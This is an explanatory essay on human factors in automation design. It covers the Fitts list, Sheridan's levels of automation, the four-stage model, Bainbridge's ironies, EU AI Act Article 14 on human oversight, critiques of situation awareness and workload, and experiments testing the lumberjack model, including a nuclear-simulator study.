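# Why modelling human operators as sets of mental functions falls short in automation design

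## How the operator came to be described as a set of mental functions

Many automated systems keep a person in charge. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room workers monitor chemical plants that mostly run themselves, and drivers oversee cars that steer themselves. Engineers call a system human-in-the-loop when a person, the operator, must act, approve, monitor or be ready to intervene. Human factors, or ergonomics, is the discipline that studies how operators and machines work together.

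Human factors researchers usually describe the operator as a set of mental functions (perceiving, knowing, deciding and monitoring) that take in information and produce decisions and actions. This model is convenient because an engineer can describe the machine in the same terms and then divide the work between operator and machine. Critics object that it leaves out the operator's body, emotions and relations with other people, and that these affect how well operators perform. Defenders reply that every model leaves things out, and that this one gives designers predictions they can use.

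Anyone who designs a human-in-the-loop system needs some model of the person. An engineer designing a cockpit alarm has to make assumptions about how soon a pilot will notice it, how the pilot will interpret it, and how much the pilot will remember of what the aircraft was doing a minute earlier. These assumptions often stay implicit in a screen layout or a time limit. Writing them down as a model at least lets someone test them.

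### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The functional model owes much to military research during and after the Second World War. Paul Fitts headed the psychology branch of the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory. In a report for the laboratory, Fitts treated displays as a problem of transmitting information, and the person at the controls as "a link in a control system". A link has inputs, outputs, delays and errors, and engineers already had mathematics for those. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes a phase from the mid-1950s to about 1970 in which researchers adapted systems-engineering models to the whole closed loop, operator included. (The loop is closed because the operator's action changes the process and the instruments show the operator the change.)

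The approach worked well for continuous steering tasks. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) recount in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that control theory let researchers separate an operator's strategy from the operator's perceptual limits. Engineers also studied how an aircraft's dynamics can make it oscillate around the path the pilot intends. The remedies include changes to the machine, such as less sensitive controls and shorter lags.

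Fitts also edited the report that contains the field's best-known list. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951) advised on how to divide responsibility between people and machines in a future air traffic control system, and made eleven comparisons between them. It rated people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It rated machines of the day better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

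Read literally, the Fitts list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people, but Henneman and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. They also listed cost, training and the upkeep of skills among the other considerations. Function allocation, the process of deciding which of a system's functions go to people and which to machines, nevertheless became a standard topic in design, although critics have disputed it since the 1960s.

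The Fitts list names abilities without explaining how they work together. Psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s explained this by treating the mind as an information processor that works in stages. The senses register a signal, perception draws on memory to recognise it, a decision selects a response, and the muscles carry it out. Each stage takes time and has a limited capacity, so an experimenter can blur a display or add a second task and infer from the delay which stage is under strain. This helped designers work out why an operator had failed to respond. If a pilot never saw a warning, the warning needs to be more conspicuous, but if the pilot saw it and misread it, the warning needs to be clearer.

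Computers then complicated the division of labour, because a person and a computer could share a single task in many ways. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, met the problem in undersea vehicles whose arms and sensors a person works from a distance. Under the arrangement that Sheridan called supervisory control, the operator directs a computer and the computer runs the physical process. The two engineers set out the possible divisions on a ten-level scale, which later researchers condensed roughly like this:

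| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
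| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person |

If the operator does nothing, the action does not go ahead at level 5 but does at level 6.

### The four-stage model of 2000

The ten levels mostly concern decisions and actions, so they have no obvious place for a machine that filters radar returns, or predicts where an aircraft will be in five minutes, but leaves the choice to the operator. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens filled this gap in 2000 by combining the levels with a simplified version of the stage model. In their model, a machine can take over work at any of four stages, and at each stage it can take over a little or a lot.

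- Acquiring information means sensing and registering data. At a low level the machine merely moves a sensor to scan a scene. Higher up it ranks or highlights the incoming data, and higher still it filters them, so that the operator never sees what it discards.
- Analysing information means drawing inferences from the data. A display that extends a trend line into the future is a fairly low level of automation, and one that merges many readings into a single value is a higher one.
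- Deciding means selecting among courses of action, and here the ten-level scale applies almost unchanged.
- Acting means carrying out the choice. The level depends on how much of the work the machine does in place of the operator's hand or voice.

Any system therefore has four levels of automation, one for each stage. Wickens, in his part of the survey by Hancock and colleagues, uses the same two dimensions to define the degree of automation, which rises as the machine gains authority and as automation reaches the later stages of deciding and acting.

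The 2000 model also includes a procedure for choosing levels. The designer picks a stage to automate and a provisional level, then examines how that level would affect the operator. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill decay. If the level does badly on these, the designer changes it and evaluates it again. Secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the risks of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits into the rest of the system. A fair criticism of the model therefore has to acknowledge that it does not simply assign the machine whatever the machine does best.

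Most later experiments rely on these criteria. Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Researchers estimate it from operators' own ratings, from performance on a second task, or from signals such as heart rate and brain activity. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley gave the concept its standard form in 1995, with these as its three levels. Researchers often test it by freezing a simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking the operator what was on them. Operators are out of the loop when they have lost touch with a process because a machine has been running it.

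Complacency is over-reliance on the machine. It introduces another measure, trust in automation, which is the attitude that a machine will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Both too much and too little trust cause problems. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) uses Parasuraman and Victor Riley's distinction between misuse, in which people over-rely on a system, and disuse, in which they neglect a system that could help them, for example after false alarms.

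Wickens links complacency, situation awareness and workload. A complacent operator stops looking, which weakens the first level of situation awareness. An operator who had no part in choosing an action remembers it less well, which weakens the second level. Workload also falls, and the expected result is better performance in routine conditions but worse performance when the automation fails. This prediction is now known as the lumberjack model. Wickens called the scheme elegant but perhaps too simple.

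### A lane-keeping car, stage by stage

In a car that holds its lane on a motorway, for example, a camera behind the windscreen acquires information by photographing the road many times a second. The level of automation is high because the driver neither aims the camera nor sees its pictures, though the driver can still see the road. Software analyses the information by finding the painted lines, estimating where the car sits between them and projecting its path a short way ahead. That level is high too, and the driver typically gets only a dashboard symbol that shows whether the system has found the lines.

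The software then selects a steering correction without offering options or waiting for approval, which puts it at about level 7 if the movement of the wheel counts as informing the driver. A motor turns the wheel. The driver can overpower the motor or switch the system off, but normally has nothing to do. A simpler car might use the same camera and software only to sound a warning when it drifts. The two cars have the same automation at the first two stages, but the lane-keeping car has the higher degree of automation because it also automates the decision and the action.

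The system does well on some criteria and less well on others. It reduces workload, which helps on a long journey unless the driver gets bored. Situation awareness is at risk because steering no longer forces the driver to look at the lane, and months of faultless running encourage complacency. Loss of skill is probably a minor worry for someone who steers by hand on other roads. On the secondary criteria, the system may work well with freshly painted lane markings and badly in roadworks, snow or low sun. A wrong correction at 120 kilometres an hour leaves the driver little time to react, since the car covers about 33 metres a second. A designer might respond by restricting the system to motorways or adding a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The designer must also decide whether driver and car take turns steering or steer together, a choice that de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink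 (2022) debate in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

The driver still has to watch the road, check that the car is detecting it correctly, and take the wheel if it is not, perhaps within a second or two. Janssen and colleagues write that such systems are meant to free drivers from steering so that they can attend to the traffic and the vehicle. But they cite a review of driver-assistance research which suggests that automation made drivers more likely to take up tasks unrelated to driving, which reduced their situation awareness and worsened their responses to alerts.

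### Bainbridge's warning

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this kind of leftover job long before such cars existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for any of them. In practice, the job is to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

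Taking over manual control needs skills that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Physical skill and knowledge both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator answering an alarm does not have that time.

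Operators also have trouble monitoring automation. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, yet they expect a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Her last irony is that the best automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get the least practice.

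She did not oppose automation, and she offered remedies such as a short spell of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and computers that assist the operator's decisions. Most of her case uses the functional model's vocabulary of memory, attention and decision, so a designer can accept it and keep the model. Other parts are harder to fit into the model. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She put this down to the value people place on their skill, which also gives them standing among their workmates, and she described the monitor's job as both very boring and very responsible. She added that the Fitts list left out the operator's motivation. More than forty years later, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applied her argument to the discipline itself, which too often treats variability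 in human performance as a liability even though its own procedures, training and automation depend on it.

### The model in current law

The functional model remains in everyday use. In an overview that grew out of a 2024 conference forum, van der Veer, Parlangeli and Mulvenna (2025), in *History, present, and future of cognitive ergonomics in Europe*, still list human information processing and mental workload among the field's key perspectives, alongside newer approaches that study whole organisations. Something very like the model has also entered legislation. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some uses in hiring, education and policing. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate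 and proportionate", the people who do the overseeing must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and "duly monitor its operation", with a view to detecting anomalies and malfunctions;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
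- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 does not mention the four-stage model, but apart from the item on automation bias, its verbs follow nearly the same order, from monitoring through interpreting and deciding to intervening. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain monitoring for long when little happens. A provider could address this problem with alarms or a lower level of automation, since the Article requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Article contains no guidance on how anyone should remain aware of a bias in their own judgement.

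None of this is binding yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted that July, kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. It also added machinery to the products that Article 14 does not directly cover. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

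When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 bars the organisation using it from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

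## The theoretical case against the functional model, and its defence

Critics of the functional model tend to claim all at once that it describes operators incompletely, predicts their performance badly and leads to bad designs. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To show that the model is incomplete, critics need only name something real about operators that it leaves out, such as fear or fatigue. To show that it predicts badly, they have to compare its forecasts with what operators actually do, preferably alongside a rival model's forecasts. To show that it leads to bad designs, they have to find systems whose faults come from the model and rule out other causes. That is hard because many organisations never apply human factors research at all. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, attribute much of this neglect to cost and schedule pressure, and many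 well-known failures to weak American regulation.

Critics say the functional model is incomplete, predicts poorly and leads to bad designs, but none of these charges follows from another. A model that omits nearly everything about a person may still predict how fast that person reacts to a light. Designers can misapply a model that predicts well, and a team with a poor model can still design a good cockpit if it tests enough prototypes with pilots. Most of the theoretical criticism directly supports only the charge of incompleteness. Critics infer the other two charges from it, and defenders have mostly disputed that inference.

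### The operator without a body

Fass (2014), in *Reclaiming human machine nature*, objects to how engineers write requirements for human-in-the-loop systems. Engineers begin by listing the operator's functions, such as knowing, planning, deciding, monitoring and verifying. They treat each one as a capacity of an "agent", meaning anything that perceives, processes information and acts towards a goal. A computer program can meet that definition as well as a person can, so the description contains only what the two have in common. Fass calls the result a disembodied "cognitive-being" and adds that engineers leave the body's needs to physical ergonomics or physiology.

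Fass then argues that cognitive science replaces the old split between body and mind with one between body and brain. Cognitive science seems to avoid dualism, the doctrine usually associated with Descartes that mind and body are separate kinds of thing, by treating the mind as the working of the brain. But it also treats the brain as a computer that processes information in feedback loops, whatever the brain is made of. Fass traces this picture to Turing's and von Neumann's theories of computing machines, Shannon and Weaver's theory of communication, and cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control through feedback.

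The examples come from settings where the body cannot be ignored. An intensive-care patient may depend on a ventilator or a dialysis machine. Divers and astronauts need equipment that keeps their bodies intact, lets them sense, move and think well enough to work, and brings them back without an embolism or circulatory collapse. In such cases, a living organism and a device that runs on physics and logic work as one system. Fass thinks that cockpits and even smartphones are becoming systems of this kind, and that designers therefore need a theory grounded in biology.

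These examples show little more than that a list of cognitive functions is incomplete. Fass reports no experiment in which the functional model gave a wrong prediction, and allows that its metaphors remain useful for designing automatic systems. A defender can also answer that it is sensible for one specialist to check that the pilot can reach the lever and another to check that the pilot will understand the alarm. This division works if the state of the body has little effect on perception and decisions, but fails if fatigue or fear changes how the pilot reads the alarm. Fass assumes that they do change it, and so proposes a replacement scheme that adds emotions to perception, decision, action and control. Some mainstream researchers lean the same way. Witchel and Westling (2019), in *A Manifesto for Cognitive Ergonomics*, want their colleagues to study emotions at work, including anxiety,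 boredom and frustration, and they describe fatigue as a motivational state as well as a physical one.

Embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its active dealings with its surroundings, gives a theoretical reason to expect such effects. Experiments suggest that a fielder running to catch a high ball watches it and keeps adjusting the run so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate. This is simpler than estimating the ball's speed and angle, calculating where it will land and running there, which would also be possible in principle. Running is then part of how the fielder finds out where the ball will land. If an engineer automated the running and left the fielder to judge the landing point, the fielder would lose the means of judging it.

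Situated cognition, a closely related view, stresses the setting in which people think, including their tools and the people around them. A maintenance worker who leaves a spanner on the valve that still needs closing is using the spanner's position as a reminder, which a memory test in a quiet laboratory would not measure.

Both views come in weaker and stronger versions, and the difference matters for design. If the body merely influences mental processes, the functional model can account for this, for example by allowing a tired operator a longer reaction time. If perceiving and acting form one continuous activity, the model has the wrong structure, because there are no separate stages to automate. Consider a driver who has lost track of what a self-steering car is doing. A designer who accepts the stage model would improve the display, while one who takes the stronger embodied view would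 keep the driver's hands on a wheel that transmits the car's actions.

Wallace, Ross and Davies (2003), in *Information Processing Models*, brought these ideas into ergonomics through their work with databases of incidents that staff report in confidence, where analysts have to sort each account into categories. They found conceptual problems in two of the three main information-processing models and explored connectionism instead, which models the mind as a network of simple linked units. They also argued that the situation in which people talk influences what an interviewer can learn from them. A train driver may well explain a missed signal differently to a manager and to a colleague. They hoped that more attention to social relations, setting and the body would help analysts build coherent, reliable categories. Their claim is modest and concerns the evidence about operators more than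 the design of their machines. But if they are right, an analyst who files an incident under "failure of perception" may be recording something about the interview as well as the driver.

### Can a machine simply take over a function?

Dekker and Woods (2002) attack function allocation itself in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list.) Allocation by list assumes that an engineer can move a function from the operator to a machine without changing the operator's other functions. Hollnagel and Dekker call this assumption the substitution principle in *The ironies of human factors*. They compare it with swapping the parts of a mechanism, which works only while the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably.

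An operator's functions do interact, as they did for the driver of the lane-keeping car and for Bainbridge's plant operators. Automating one job therefore changes how well people do the jobs that remain. It also creates new jobs, such as working out what the machine is doing and why. The list in effect compares the machine with an operator whose work will change once the machine arrives. Dekker and Woods conclude that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms people's practice and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would replace the question of whether people or machines should do each job with "How do we make them get along together?"

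de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, answer on the list's behalf. They treat it as a scientific theory whose aim is to explain the allocations that engineers have already made. They then judge it on six criteria: plausible assumptions, consistency with existing knowledge, intelligibility, simplicity, fit with observed data, and power to predict new cases. The case is most persuasive on simplicity and fit. Engineers do mostly automate routine, repetitive work and leave diagnosis and planning to people, as the list would lead one to expect. A 1997 review that they cite found that practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other allocation technique.

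They also show that Fitts and his colleagues foresaw much of the later criticism. In the 1951 report, Fitts's team urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these broke down. The team warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their manual skill, and recommended active roles for operators because activity keeps them alert. It also distinguished four arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to control by people with machine assistance, 27 years before Sheridan and Verplank set out their ten levels.

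But this defence does not fully answer the criticism. Dekker and Woods criticise the list as a method for deciding what to automate, whereas de Winter and Dodou defend it as a description of what engineers do automate, and state that it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. The description can be accurate even if the practice is bad, and Bainbridge saw this same practice as the source of the trouble. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". The claim that the list holds over time has also weakened since 2011, when de Winter and Dodou granted that machines had overtaken people on some entries but argued that people in highly automated systems still did the inductive reasoning and the improvising. Machines can now do much more of both.

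Their counter-argument is harder to answer. They write that engineers cannot use theories of partnership between people and machines to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to test against data or each other. For example, advice to make the car and driver work well together does not settle which of them should brake. They cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to engage with engineers can seriously abandon the question of allocation.

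The substitution argument applies less to the four-stage model of 2000 than to the Fitts list, because the model's procedure already requires the designer to check how each level of automation would affect the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens complained in 2008 that Dekker and his co-authors had caricatured their framework as "abracadabra" and made several factual and conceptual errors in describing it. I think the objection still holds only as a point about foresight.

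The procedure catches only the side effects the designer thinks to measure, but Dekker has argued that new human strengths and weaknesses often appear in ways nobody anticipated. The more a simulator trial can reveal before a system goes into service, the less serious this gap is.

### The dispute over situation awareness and workload

Those checks are reliable only if the concepts behind them are sound. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that human factors is prone to "folk models", everyday notions that pass for scientific ones. Their main example is complacency. They say that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller, measurable parts, that no observation can refute it, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, repeats the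 warning for practitioners, saying that an investigator who writes "complacency" in place of "human error" has still explained nothing.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, uses an example from the psychologist John Flach to show how such labels are used to justify each other. Investigators conclude that a crew lost situation awareness because it was complacent, and when asked how they know it was complacent, they point to the lost situation awareness. Dekker regards "loss of situation awareness" as a judgement in hindsight, based on the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. Since investigators always know more, they can always reach this judgement. According to Dekker, 85 per cent of the reports that Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to loss of situation awareness. He also describes a criminal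 case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in causing two deaths. The concept gave prosecutors a new way to blame the operator, although the discipline that supplied it used to explain errors by the design of equipment.

A reply in the same journal, *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), rejects the choice between keeping the concept in this form and giving it up. It argues that Dekker would be right if situation awareness were a matter of a faulty human component, but that whole systems lose it rather than individual people.

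Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defend the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They point to a large body of experiments on all three and argue that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, with computational models as a supplement. They also argue that the concepts are distinct from performance and falsifiable.

An experiment can avoid the circularity that Flach described by measuring situation awareness before the outcome. A researcher scores each operator's situation awareness, then makes the automation fail and times the recovery. If operators with low scores recover as well as the others, the prediction has failed. Dekker's complaint is sound against investigators who infer the state of mind from the crash, because that reasoning is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers study characteristics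 of performance instead of uncertain states of mind. But while an autopilot is flying well, the aircraft's performance looks much the same whether the pilot is following the flight or daydreaming. A designer who wants to know in advance which pilot will cope with a failure needs some measure besides performance.

Researchers disagree about how well measures of situation awareness predict performance. Endsley and Sasangohar cite Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies, in which 89 per cent of the studies that used objective measures found that situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues arrived at 0.26 in a 2022 analysis. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with variation in the scores, about 21 per cent on Endsley's estimate and 7 per cent on the lower one. Endsley and Sasangohar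 object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspect of awareness ought to bear on which aspect of performance. The objection is fair in principle, since knowing an aircraft's altitude need not help a pilot manage its fuel, but it helps the defence only if researchers specify the pairings before they see the results.

de Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, read the lower figure as a sign of weakness, and attribute part of the difference to selective reporting. In a follow-up, de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, add that even a respectable correlation would not settle the matter. Almost any self-rating, including self-confidence, correlates with performance at 0.2 to 0.5. Researchers would have to show that low situation awareness differs from being distracted or forgetful, or from believing that one could have done better. De Winter had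 defended the Fitts list in 2011, so the people who doubt these concepts are not always the people who reject function allocation.

The evidence on workload is weaker still. Textbooks distinguish mental workload from the demands of a task, the effort a person puts in and how well the person does. Yet the most widely used questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, combines people's ratings of those same things. Questionnaires, reaction times and bodily signals are all supposed to measure workload, but they correlate only weakly with one another. De Winter has taught the subject for years without arriving at a consistent account of it, and now equates workload with whatever a given experiment measures, such as the widening of the pupils. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that the measures disagree because they tap different aspects of how people perceive and respond to workload. If so, a designer who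 reads that a new display "reduces workload" needs to know which measure went down.

De Winter and Eisma also argue that the discipline's warnings about supervising automation have held up poorly outside the laboratory, citing an interview study in which some Tesla drivers described themselves as more attentive with Autopilot on. Endsley and Sasangohar point to recalls and documented deaths, and note that nobody has data that properly compare Autopilot with manual driving in similar conditions. Without such data, neither the warnings nor the reassurances can count as successful predictions.

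### Human variability as a fault

In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the view of the operator behind these methods came from engineers, who extended their precise vocabulary for machines to people. A good machine component does the same thing every time, so in this vocabulary a worker who does the job differently on different days looks like a defective part. Organisations therefore usually train people to fit the machine, write procedures and insist on compliance, design controls that narrow the choices, or automate the task.

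They develop the point with the finite automaton, a standard mathematical model of a machine or program, which has five elements:

A = (We, O, S, λ, δ)

Here I is the set of inputs, O the set of outputs and S the set of internal states. From the current state and the input, the rule λ determines the next state and the rule δ determines the output. The machine behaves sensibly only for inputs that the rules cover. If the operator does something else, the machine may do nothing, drop into a default state, or register the action as a different input and enter a state that nobody planned for. The operator's action depends in turn on how he or she reads the machine's output. The designer must therefore assume that operators will read each output in one of a few expected ways, and so in effect models the operator as a second automaton connected to the first. Real people can read the same display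 in many ways, depending on what else is going on.

Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams by Cook and Woods to show how people cope with the mismatch. The teams had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass, but its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen. The equipment worked because people used it in ways its designers had not imagined. Hollnagel and Dekker describe this as the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and argue that human variability makes up for it. If so, efforts to eliminate variability would weaken the system they are meant to protect.

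The anaesthetic case is evidence that designers went wrong, which most of the theoretical literature does not provide, but it is less clear that the functional model was to blame. A designer using that model could have asked which information the anaesthetist needed and when, and might then have produced the right screen in the first place. Describing people by their functions also does not require treating variation as a defect. The Fitts list itself includes improvising among human strengths. De Winter and Dodou add that the foreword to the 1951 report contains a warning against using only the "machine" model of human behaviour, although Hollnagel and Dekker can quote the same report on human fallibility. Their argument is strongest against the management practice of enforcing uniformity.

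Variability also causes accidents, and Hollnagel and Dekker accept that someone has to keep it "within acceptable limits". They propose finding out why people work as they do, for example by asking staff what obstacles they face. This is sensible advice for an existing workplace, but it is less useful to someone designing a plant that has no staff yet, who must decide in advance which departures from procedure the controls should permit.

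Hollnagel and Woods's alternative is the joint cognitive system, which treats people and machines as one unit that keeps a process under control. Fass counts this among the reductive models too. The 1983 definition that Hollnagel and Dekker quote gives this some support, since it describes a cognitive system as goal-oriented and "based on symbol manipulation", and mentions neither a body nor emotions. Someone could therefore accept the whole case against substitution and still model the operator without a body.

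### From "incomplete" to "useless"

De Winter and Dodou concede nearly every omission that critics have found in the Fitts list, including motivation, emotion, fatigue, stress, learning, differences between individuals, and the organisation in which people work. They reply that it is "illusory and objectionable" to expect a scientific model to capture all of these, and that more detailed models tend to apply to fewer situations. One of their examples is a model that estimates a driver's workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, then calculates how long the car should wait between messages. They doubt that the calculation would hold outside the laboratory. De Winter and Eisma extend this warning to systems thinking, in which everything relates to everything and nothing can be tested.

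Every model leaves something out, so incompleteness alone does not make the functional model useless. But this defence does not show that a particular omission is harmless, because it applies equally to dangerous and trivial omissions. The size of the error depends on the question the designer is asking.

Suppose an aircraft's computer will carry out an emergency manoeuvre unless the pilot vetoes it in time (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). In simulator trials, rested pilots who expect the warning respond in two seconds, and the designer allows four. Leaving fear out of the model does no harm if a frightened pilot who did not expect the warning needs three seconds. But if that pilot needs six, the manoeuvre begins before the pilot can veto it, and the designer could not have learned this from the trials.

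## Experiments on whether the functional model predicts expert performance

Critics who say that the functional model predicts badly need a specific, testable prediction. The lumberjack model, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, predicts that more automation improves routine work and lowers workload but makes failures harder to handle. Researchers built this prediction from parts of the functional model, using loss of situation awareness to explain the harm. The evidence comes mostly from students in laboratories, and researchers have argued since 2018 about whether the prediction holds for professionals.

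### The 2014 meta-analysis

Some experiments had found the trade-off, some had not, and some had suggested that a medium level of automation was best. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by outcome, tying conditions that did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A positive value here means that the outcome rose with automation.

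This method discards a lot of information. Suppose an experiment has three conditions and only the most automated one does significantly better than the others. Of the three pairs of conditions, two follow the order of automation and one is tied, so the version of tau that allows for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82, whether the advantage is a second or a minute. An experiment too small to detect a real difference scores zero.

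| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau | Experiments that fit the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance improves | +0.51 | 12 of 16 |
| Performance after a breakdown gets worse | −0.34 | 5 of 9 |
| Self-rated workload falls | −0.24 | 6 of 12 |
| Situation awareness falls | −0.29 | 5 of 11 |

The benefit to routine work is clear, but the other averages are less certain. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.03 for performance after a breakdown, 0.04 for situation awareness and 0.05 for workload. Two-tailed tests would double these values, putting all three above the usual 0.05 threshold. One-tailed tests are defensible when researchers commit to a direction beforehand, as these did, but the evidence for automation's drawbacks is still weaker than the evidence for its benefits.

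The most striking result came from six experiments that compared automation which only gathers or analyses information with automation which also selects an action. Moving from the first kind to the second had an average correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This suggests that designers should leave the operator some part in choosing what to do if recovery matters. But Onnasch and colleagues picked out this subset after their main analysis, and the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both co-written by Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

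Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Airline pilots in a full simulator did routine work better with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Military personnel handled simulated drones in the other two experiments, one of which found no effect and the other that routine performance got worse. Onnasch and colleagues had scored three of the four experiments for situation awareness, and none showed a loss. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model may suit simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems had little evidence to rely on.

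That is a fair description of the evidence, but these four studies cannot show that the effect is absent. One of the drone studies had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. The 20 controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than without it, as the model would suggest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so it counted as a tie.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

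Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, then tested the model themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They used data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. A computerised system guided them through operating procedures and could carry out some of the steps. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

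The crews began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The operators were supposed to close a separate block valve. A further disturbance followed, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief system back into use, so if a crew had not dealt with the stuck valve, the plant lost coolant and its temperature fell quickly. The experimenters randomly assigned four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to the conditions.

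The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness, and asked the operators how well they had worked with the automation. Response time, task performance and workload did not differ reliably between the four conditions. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, gives a borderline result for the overall test (p = 0.05). A test for a steady upward trend gave p = 0.01, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30 per cent of the relevant variation.

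The presentation compares this result with other simulator studies. In one, at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. In another, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supervised. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew was out of the loop and asked experts to examine the 17 most likely cases. They did not find the performance loss they had expected. That study was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

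### What counts as a failure of automation

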